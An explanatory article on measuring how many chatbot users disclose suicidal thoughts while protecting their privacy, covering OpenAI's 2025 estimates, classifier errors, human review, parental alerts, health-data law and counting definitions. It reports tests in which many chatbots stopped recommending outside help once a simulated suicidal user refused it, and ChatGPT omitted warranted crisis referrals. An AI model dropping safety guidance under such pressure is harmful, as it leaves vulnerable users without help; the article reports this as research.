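# How to measure how often chatbots encounter suicidal users while protecting their privacy

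## What is being counted, and why counting is hard to square with privacy

Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's life. Its more severe forms involve a plan or an intent to act. Some people voice such thoughts to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companies and regulators want to know how many. To find out, they have to estimate prevalence, which is the share of users, conversations or messages that show signs of suicidal ideation in a given period. Each of these measures requires a person or a program to examine what people wrote, and these messages are among the most private things anyone types into a computer.

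### OpenAI's estimate of October 2025

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The New York Times, 2025), so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

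The user estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it probably excludes a person who wrote about wishing to be dead but mentioned no plan. The message estimate also covers implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. Because the two percentages differ in both definition and unit, readers cannot calculate one from the other.

OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are extremely rare, so small differences in method can change the reported number substantially. It said the figures came from an initial analysis and might change materially as it refined its definitions and measurement methods and as user behavior changed. It also warned that later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but the categories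 in its post overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

The post contains no margin of error, no sample size and no error rates for the system that found the conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, based the psychosis and attachment estimates on a statistical sample of conversations, which it analysed after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The suicide estimate presumably has the same origin. Without more information, an outsider who saw a later figure of 0.12% or 0.20% could not tell whether the users or the method had changed.

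No later figure from OpenAI had come to light by early December 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), posted on 27 February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and described planned safeguards, but gave no new estimate of prevalence. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT followed in October. The figures Reuters reported from it, in a story that Geo News ran as *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), concern time spent and reminders to take a break. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective". That category includes emotional support, advice and companionship of every sort, so it cannot be used as a count of suicidal users.

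Other writers keep using the October 2025 estimate, often without its cautions, because there is nothing newer. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper about a safety test for chatbots, cites OpenAI as reporting that 1.2 million people a week "express suicide intent or plan". OpenAI's post gave only percentages, and it described "indicators of potential" planning or intent. The review article *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the 0.15% to 900 million users, which gives about 1.3 million people. The increase from 1.2 million comes entirely from growth in ChatGPT's user base, with no new measurement. The share may have changed since 2025, because new users may differ from old ones in age, country and what they want from a chatbot, and the chatbot itself has changed. The review also applies the broad definition, explicit or implicit ideation or intent, to the user figure, for which OpenAI used the narrow one.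 Its message total is wrong too, because 0.05% of the 2.4 billion messages it cites is 1.2 million, not 12 million.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Cases, flags and errors

No team could read the conversations of 800 million people, so companies use a classifier, a program (often a language model) that labels a text as showing suicidal ideation or not. A positive label is called a flag, even if it is wrong.

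Anthropic runs a classifier of this kind on its chat website, Claude.ai, and describes it as a small AI model that scans active conversations. When it flags one, a banner appears that points the user to helplines. The classifier flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. That is reasonable for a banner, since showing a novelist a helpline number does little harm, but a count of the same flags would include novelists as well as people who may be suicidal.

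The table shows how flags differ from true cases among 10,000 hypothetical users in one week. In this example, 20 of them expressed suicidal ideation, and the classifier gives each user one label.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No suicidal ideation | 24 | 9,956 | 9,980 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The prevalence is 20 in 10,000, or 0.20%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,956 of 9,980, or 99.76%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Computer scientists usually say "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value, and OpenAI's post uses those words.

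This classifier labels 9,972 of the 10,000 users correctly, but most of its flags are wrong. Reporting the share of flagged users as the prevalence would give 0.40%, double the true rate. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote about a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test "may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". It explained that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

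The table also shows why OpenAI warned about small changes in method. If an engineer loosens the classifier a little, so that it flags 48 of the non-cases instead of 24, specificity drops by about a quarter of a percentage point, to 99.52%. Flags rise 60%, from 40 to 64, while the number of people with suicidal thoughts is still 20.

Statisticians can correct for errors like these if they know how large the errors are. To find out, they need a validation sample, a set of texts that people have labelled, to check the classifier's labels against. This creates the first conflict between measurement and privacy, because somebody has to read what the 40 flagged users wrote to discover that 24 of the flags are false. The four missed cases are harder to find because they are among the 9,960 users the classifier did not flag. The only way to find them is to examine those users' conversations, nearly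 all of which are about something else.

### What goes unseen without a count

The case for counting despite the privacy problem rests on what happened before OpenAI looked for users in distress. In early 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the company's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came that March, when users emailed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders about extraordinary conversations they were having with ChatGPT. By November the two reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people who went through mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

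Those cases show that the harm was real but not how common it was, because they are the ones that families, lawyers and journalists happened to hear about. A company that relies on complaints also learns least about the users who tell nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old American woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but blamed her job search.

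Controlled tests fill part of the gap. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help. All the chatbots recommended such help at the start, but eight dropped the recommendation after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five pairs of successive versions, the newer one dropped it sooner. Tests like this measure how a chatbot responds to suicidal users but not how often it encounters them, and the number of people affected depends on both. A chatbot that mishandles one such conversation in ten affects far more people on a service with a million suicidal users a week than on one with 50.

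A company needs the same information to judge whether its own fixes work. In the October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and an updated model had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI set those standards itself, so the estimate should be read with some caution. But neither OpenAI nor an outside auditor could have made this comparison on real traffic without first identifying those conversations.

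### What a count requires a company to process

The privacy objection starts from who the users are and why they chose a chatbot. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from AI. Most were already in clinical care. The most common reason respondents gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, and lack of access to care mattered less. Many of these users, then, were telling a chatbot what they were reluctant to tell someone they knew. Similarly, Nepal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts appeared largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from people.

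The survey is small, and its participants had all already used AI for support, so it cannot show what share of chatbot users have told nobody else. It is better evidence of what they want to happen next. Preference for crisis escalation, in which the chatbot steers the conversation towards emergency help, was lower among participants with more severe clinical conditions. If people come to believe that a company scans their chats for signs of suicidal thinking, some may stop writing about it. They would lose an outlet, and the company's estimate would fall without anyone being better off. None of these studies tested that effect directly, but a measurement programme has to account for it.

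In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". But some of its staff do read disturbing chats, and in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* one former reader recalls feeling that she "read people's diaries for a living".

Human review of conversations is the most obvious intrusion on privacy, but labeling them is also intrusive. Before a classifier runs, suicidal disclosures are scattered through a company's stored conversations and hard to find. Afterwards, the company may hold a list of accounts marked as suicidal, which a hacker could steal, a court could demand or an insurer could want to buy. In the imaginary population above, 24 of the 40 people on that list would be there by mistake. A count requires only the total, but the company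 has to design its system so that it doesn't keep the list.

A published figure can also identify people if it is detailed enough. A single percentage for all of ChatGPT exposes no one, but a weekly figure for teenage users in one small town might count only one or two people, and a neighbour could guess who they are. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, which the publisher enforces by adding random noise. It protects users from people who read the statistic, but not from the company that computed it, which has already processed their conversations.

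## Detecting, intervening and counting need different data

The amount of user data a company must hold depends on why it runs a classifier. The company can use a flag to make the chatbot answer more carefully, to alert someone who knows the user, or to add to a weekly count. One classifier can serve all three purposes, but only alerts require the company to know who the user is and to have a person check each flag. The table lists the minimum requirements for each use.

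| | Answering the user | Alerting someone | Producing a statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stores | Nothing beyond the open conversation | The flag, the conversation and the contact's details | A yes-or-no marker for each account, then a total |
| For how long | Until the conversation ends | Until reviewers decide, and longer if anyone may appeal | The markers until the week ends, the total for good |
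| Linked to whom | Whoever is typing | A named user and a second person | Nobody, once the markers are gone |
| Who sees it | Nobody but the user | Reviewers and, in brief, the contact | Anyone who reads the figure |

To answer well, a chatbot needs a flag that a user may be suicidal only while the conversation is open. OpenAI's (2025) overview of its safeguards describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and others that block replies that go against the model's safety training. Neither kind requires a lasting record of who triggered it.

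Counting needs slightly more data, because a user with three flagged conversations in a week should count once. A program can attach a marker to each flagged account, add up the markers at the end of the week and then delete them. For the 10,000 imaginary users of the previous section, only the number 40 would remain. People still have to read a sample of conversations to find out how many flags are wrong, but they don't need to know who wrote them. The 24 false flags don't hurt anyone if analysts know roughly how many there are and correct the total, whereas an alert system with the same errors would send false alerts to 24 families.

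In practice, companies keep the conversations themselves, whether or not they keep the flags. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Even "temporary" chats, which never appear in a user's history, may stay on its systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*).

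### Human reviewers and alerts

OpenAI uses its flags for more than counting. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), which mainly concerns violence, says that automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it along with the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behavior over time. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI has two programs in which such a review can lead to a message to someone other than the user.

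OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025. A parent or guardian links their account to that of a teenager aged 13 to 17, who has to agree. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that if the system detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case and contacts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms because it considered this better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services if it could not reach a parent. A month earlier, it had said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

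OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says the alerts are on by default in linked accounts and now also cover disordered eating. A notification includes the type of concern but none of the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can end the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but the parent is told if the teenager does so.

Adults can choose a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user name one adult, who must accept within a week. Reviewers aim to look at each case in under an hour, and the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. Unusually, OpenAI promises on its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that no conversation will go to human review under the feature unless ChatGPT has first told the user that it may notify the contact.

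Human review is hard at ChatGPT's scale. The Pulitzer Center's reporting describes "a tiny group" of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. A classifier with the same error rates as the one in the previous section would find 960,000 of the 1.2 million users a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate and wrongly flag about 1.9 million others. Spending five minutes on each flagged user would take about 6,000 full-time reviewers. A company that sends alerts therefore has to set a much stricter threshold than one that only counts, and it will miss many people whom a good statistic would include.

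People other than safety reviewers also read chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies to help improve the model. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

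A conversation can reveal a lot about a user even after the username is removed. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 240 users, each with a profile from a US health survey, and told it to treat personal details as private. Another model read the conversations and tried to recover 21 facts about each user. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most private. The conversations were synthetic, and a fact such as taking medication doesn't reveal a person's name. But a reader who already knew the user might well recognize them, so a company should treat its validation sample as sensitive even after removing the names.

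### The October 2026 test of parental alerts

In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, published *ChatGPT for Teens*, the most detailed outside test of the parental alerts. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's. Posing as one of four invented teenagers, they disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none led to an alert.

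A longer series of tests did trigger alerts. Before OpenAI launched its new teen mode in August 2026, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a crisis referral, which points the user to a hotline or similar service. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, which triggered two more alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic concerned.

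Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager's first disclosure would not trigger an alert. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and the testers found that some of theirs had been linked for less time than that and some for more. The lack of alerts from the newer links therefore can't show whether history matters, and four alerts are too few to show what triggers them. The missed alerts matter to parents whatever the cause. By OpenAI's explanation, a parent who links accounts because of a crisis that evening may hear nothing for the first few hours.

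### Safety summaries and the pull towards keeping more

OpenAI carries signs of risk from one conversation to the next, whether or not the alerts depend on history. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern and that it keeps them for "a limited time", but does not say how long.

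A user might write on Monday that they see no point in going on, then open a new chat on Thursday to ask how to find a home for their dog. A classifier given only Thursday's chat would treat the question as ordinary. To connect the two, the system must have stored something on Monday, when nobody could know whether there would be a Thursday conversation. It therefore has to keep notes on many people who will never need them. Detecting subtler signs requires notes on more people, and connecting conversations further apart requires keeping those notes longer.

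OpenAI reports that in its internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses rose by 50% in long single conversations and, with the default model at the time, by 39% in tests across several conversations. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 39% rise could mean going from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

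A summary is much shorter than a transcript, but like a list of flagged accounts, it would let a thief find vulnerable users without searching through conversations. A company might also be tempted to estimate prevalence by counting accounts that have a summary, since this would not require a new classifier. The estimate would then depend on account-level records that a count does not need, and it would change whenever engineers changed the rules for writing summaries.

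### Whether counting creates a duty to help

Many people will find it disturbing that a company could count suicidal users without trying to reach each one, because they think that knowing someone is in danger creates a responsibility to help. A therapist who learned that a patient was in danger could not just count the patient, but Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that the mandatory reporting rules for therapists did not apply to ChatGPT. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened, according to the news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*.

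Laura Reiley, the mother of the woman in NPR's story who confided only in ChatGPT, has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the chatbot conversations of users who have died. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that she rejected Altman's answer that OpenAI relies on expert guidance but that experts are still unsure how best to handle users in crisis.

A chatbot can help a suicidal user during the conversation without anyone keeping a record. It can respond with care, suggest a hotline and encourage the user to talk to someone they trust. But a system that only counts these users doesn't identify them, so the company can't use it to call them.

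Both positions have problems. The objection assumes that an alert helps the person it concerns. Often it might, but one of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's test had an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The testers treated the missing alert as a failure, although a careful reviewer might have decided not to send one. False alarms also do harm. People with more severe conditions, who wanted crisis escalation least in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, might stop confiding in a chatbot that reported them.

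The reply assumes that chatbots help reliably, and they don't yet. Common Sense Media found that after the August launch, ChatGPT omitted more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the group's experts considered warranted. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Nepal and colleagues found that many chatbots stop recommending outside help once a user has refused it. A chatbot can help within a single conversation without keeping a record, but taking account of earlier conversations requires some kind of record, as the safety summaries show.

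The company also has some way of identifying these users. The counting system may not identify them, but the same company holds the chats under named accounts and already flags some of them for other reasons. The better defense of anonymous counting is that it serves a different purpose. A company can use it to learn how many people depend on its chatbot's answers and whether those answers are improving, which creates a strong duty to fix the answers. A duty to contact particular people needs a separate justification, such as consent, as in Trusted Contact, or a parent's responsibility for a child.

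### What health-data law allows

The law similarly distinguishes statistics from decisions about individuals. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, including data about a person's health, unless one of ten exceptions applies. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that this prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. A flag for suicidal ideation would therefore probably count as health data even if it were wrong, and so would the temporary markers used to produce a weekly count.

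Explicit consent is the most straightforward of the exceptions. Another covers a person's vital interests, but only if they are physically or legally unable to consent, and most people typing to a chatbot are able to. OpenAI cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for handling the details of trusted contacts. Article 9 does not list legitimate interests as an exception, so that basis alone could not justify labeling the user as suicidal.

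The GDPR also has an exception for statistics, though the company must be able to point to an EU or national law that provides for the work. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one, but the GDPR treats statistics as a compatible purpose if the company has suitable safeguards. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, add that the result must be aggregate and that nobody may use it, or the personal data behind it, to support decisions about a particular person. A company that counted users under this rule and then sent alerts from the same flags would lose the rule's protection. When Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicidal intent in 2017, it left out the EU because of privacy law, according to TechCrunch.

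The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not general-purpose chatbots. Washington and Nevada passed similar laws in 2023 to help fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm from other data, and it treats inferring as a form of collecting. The company needs the user's consent unless the collection is necessary for a service the user requested. A classifier that helps a chatbot answer safely could reasonably count as part of the service, but the case is weaker for one that produces a statistic.

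Consent means little if users misunderstand what happens to their chats, and many seem to. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Some mistakenly believed that HIPAA protected these conversations as it protects what they tell a therapist. Participants also tended to confuse the chatbot's apparent empathy with accountability, and to think emotional disclosures needed less protection than financial or location data. The sample is small, but its members came from an online research panel and are probably more comfortable with technology than most people, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

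Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT users don't know that people read their chats. Al-Sibai reported a furious reaction online when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats against others to the police. That anger suggests users had not expected this.

### Court orders, breaches and a bankruptcy

Stored chats can reach people neither the user nor the company expected. Smith (2025) quotes Altman as saying that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce" users' most sensitive conversations. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright case obtained a court order that made OpenAI keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but the company said in October that it was still storing data from April to September under restricted access. The court also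 ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that ruling in January 2026. Although the case was about copyright, the orders also applied to any chats about suicide among those records.

A breach can be worse because whoever gets the data may want to use it against the people it describes. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, sent ransom demands to individual patients and published some of their therapy notes. Chatbots have also leaked data, as in March 2023, when a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

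Companies can also sell the data, or it can be sold when they go bankrupt. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

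A court has allowed a comparable transfer before. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued that June to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their consent, but later that month a judge approved the sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of the company's founders.

Washington's act normally requires a user's signed authorization before a company sells their health data. But a transfer in bankruptcy doesn't count as a sale if the buyer takes control of the business and complies with the act. If the court approves the sale of Character.AI, the buyer may therefore get an adult's conversation with a character about suicidal thoughts without that user's authorization.

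## Deciding what counts as a case and who is in the denominator

A company can limit these risks by deciding what to count before it labels anyone's messages, because a broader definition or a longer period means processing more text or keeping records longer. It has to decide how severe suicidal thoughts must be, whether hints count, how to treat fiction or worry about a friend, whether to count users or messages, over what period, and whose accounts to include. Some of these choices can change the result more than tenfold.

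### Where on the severity scale a case begins

Clinicians already have a scale for this, the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, originally designed for clinical trials. *Psychometric validation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity rating scale in Spanish-speaking adolescents* lists its five levels of ideation, given here in plainer words.

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead |
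| 2 | Thoughts of ending their life, with no specifics |
| 3 | Thoughts that include how, but no plan and no intent to act |
| 4 | Some intent to act, but no specific plan |
| 5 | A specific plan and the intent to carry it out |

The scale covers behavior separately, including preparations and past attempts.

The upper levels should be counted separately because they carry more risk. In *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), which reported the first tests of the scale, adolescents whose worst past ideation had included intent had four times the risk of a later attempt as those with current ideation of any kind, including a wish to be dead. OpenAI's figure for users, which covers only planning or intent, corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5. Hospitals use a similar cut-off. In *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, patients who reported intent, a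 plan or recent suicidal behavior counted as high risk. Those who had only thought about how they might do it counted as moderate risk, and those with less specific thoughts as low risk.

The scale depends on someone asking questions, though. A nurse who hears that a patient wishes to be dead goes on to ask about intent and plans. If a user writes the same thing to a chatbot and then changes the subject, an analyst reading the chat could only assign level 1, even if a follow-up question would have revealed a plan. The chatbot's behavior therefore affects the count. If an update makes it ask suicidal users directly about plans, more of them will probably mention one, raising the number at levels 4 and 5 even if nobody's state of mind has changed.

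Researchers disagree most about the lowest level. The Columbia scale's first question covers a wish to fall asleep and not wake up, so a user who writes "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" is at level 1. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a mental health AI safety study of 20,000 real conversations, counts this sentence only if the conversation also contains indirect warning signs. The two sets of rules would therefore give different totals for the same chats.

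*Beyond the Flag* (2026) blurs the lower boundary in another way. Its annotator sorted 516 posts into four levels adapted from the Columbia scale, and the "ideation" level included "significant distress" as well as passive suicidal thoughts. A company that used this definition would count some people who are very unhappy but have not mentioned death. The annotator put only 54 posts in this level, partly because the boundary was hard to draw.

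Implicit signs are harder still, because there may be no sentence for a reviewer to point to. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) reviewed the histories of 150 Reddit users who later posted in r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum. Before their first post there, 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal, and the other 13% had expressed only indirect or vague distress. A definition limited to explicit signs would have missed all of them until that first post. A broader definition might have caught only the 13%, along with many vaguely distressed users who never became suicidal. Chatbot users may be more open, since moderators on other Reddit forums remove explicit disclosures. A company that includes implicit signs should report them separately, so that readers can see how much of the total rests on inference.

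### Fiction, worry about others and past thoughts

Many people write about suicide without being suicidal. *CompAlssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted a post only if its author expressed suicidal ideation or behavior of their own, which settles most of these cases. The study had a language model apply the Columbia screening questions to each post twice and kept the post as suicidal only if both passes agreed. The two passes matched closely, but a model can make the same mistake twice, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were correct.

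Under this rule, a user worried about a suicidal friend is not a case, and neither is a student writing an essay about suicide rates. In *Beyond the Flag*, supportive messages to others, reports of concern about someone else and general references to suicide made up 127 of the 516 posts, or almost a quarter. The researchers did not choose the posts at random, so that share would not hold for chatbot traffic, but it shows that a loose label such as "suicide-related" could count many people without suicidal thoughts. The worried user may still need a hotline number, even though the count leaves the conversation out.

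Fiction and role-play are harder to classify because the "I" in the text may be a character. Most people who write a sad scene are only writing fiction, but some may find it easier to express their own thoughts through a character, and the text alone may not show which is happening. Analysts can add a third label, "unclear", and publish a range. If 20 of 10,000 users are clear cases and another five are unclear, the company would report 0.20% to 0.25%.

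The definition of a case needs a time limit for past thoughts. The Columbia screening questions cover thoughts from the past month, and the hospital program treated suicidal behavior as high risk only if it had happened within three months. The rules in *Beyond Simulations* exclude vague mentions of past thoughts and statements such as "I used to wish I were dead but I don't anymore". Chatbot users rarely say when they had a thought, so a workable rule is to count a statement unless the user indicates that the thoughts have ended.

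A weekly figure therefore counts people in the week they wrote to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, which may not be the week they had them. It leaves out users who had such thoughts but didn't write about them, so it is bound to be lower than the number of users who had suicidal thoughts.

### How far a definition can move the figure

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, August 2026) measured how much definitions matter. The researchers took 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had a language model score each from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained and how severe the distress was.

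They then counted the same conversations under two definitions. The conservative one required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The expansive one required only that mental health came up, even as a side topic, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) met it, 23 times as many.

The margins of error are very narrow, at 0.20% to 0.22% for the first percentage and 4.84% to 4.95% for the second, but they cover only random variation in which conversations were sampled. They don't reflect the choice of definition or the classifier's mistakes, so either percentage alone could look more certain than it is. When human reviewers checked a sample of the classifier's flags, about a third were wrong.

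The conservative definition requires explicit help-seeking, so it would exclude a user who wrote that they wanted to die but asked for nothing. It is therefore not a stricter test of danger, and neither percentage is an estimate of suicidal ideation. Neither definition used the score for severe distress.

McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report three tiers of conversation. The top tier is crisis or high-risk conversations, which a company needs to be able to detect reliably and escalate. The second tier is clinically framed conversations, where someone should check whether the chatbot's advice is accurate and whether it refers people to care when it should. The broadest tier is emotional and interpersonal conversations in general, which may raise concerns about dependence on the chatbot or its suitability for young people.

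Tiers like these would make it harder to present 4.90% and 0.21% as rival answers to the same question. But McBain and colleagues did not sort their own conversations into the tiers, and they give no rule for borderline cases. A user who mentions a passing wish to be dead while asking how to find a therapist could belong in either of the top two. The Columbia levels can supply such a rule for suicide. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether monitoring by tier would improve anyone's health.

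### Users, conversations and messages

The unit of counting can be a message, a conversation, or a user in a given week. The table shows how the same 20 suicidal users produce three different percentages in an imaginary week. The numbers are invented, except for the average of 26 messages per user, which is close to ChatGPT's real average.

| Unit | Total | With suicidal ideation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
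| Users | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% |
| Conversations | 30,000 | 30 | 0.10% |
| Messages | 260,000 | 130 | 0.05% |

The share of messages is lower because the 20 users wrote an average of 6.5 messages each about suicide, while the average user wrote 26 messages in total. OpenAI's figures of 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages can likewise both be correct.

OpenAI's figure of 0.05% is the share of messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so it should be multiplied by the number of messages, not users. One news outlet appears to have multiplied it by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users when it reported "nearly 400,000" users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the best public source for the number of messages. It reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025,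 which gives about 9 million messages a week with signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The number was probably somewhat higher by October, when ChatGPT had more users. This estimate assumes that the percentage refers to messages written by users, because OpenAI's post doesn't make clear whether the chatbot's replies count.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many such messages each suicidal user sends on average, because OpenAI's post uses a broader definition for messages than for users and does not give the number of users who meet the broader one. Someone who hinted once that they wished to be dead would add to the 9 million messages without being among the 0.15% of users, who would have been 1.05 million people in July. Dividing the messages among those 1.05 million people gives between eight and nine each, but if three times as many people met the broader definition, the average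 would be about three.

Daily totals cause similar confusion. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day that July, and 0.05% of 2.5 billion is 1.25 million. That is a number of messages per day, so it does not confirm the estimate of 1.2 million suicidal users per week, although the two numbers are close.

Shares of messages also depend heavily on how much people write. If one of the 20 users in the table sends 130 more messages about suicide in a single conversation, the share of messages doubles to 0.10%, while the shares of users and conversations stay the same. The share of messages can also fall because people use a chatbot more for other things. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If everyone in the table sent 50% more messages in total but wrote no more about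 suicide, the share of messages would fall from 0.05% to 0.03%, and a company could mistake the drop for progress.

Counting conversations is a compromise, but the count depends on users' habits, since some start a new chat for every question and others keep one open for months. In addition, most conversations of people with poor mental health are about other topics. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), participants with higher scores on a depression questionnaire devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for those with lower scores.

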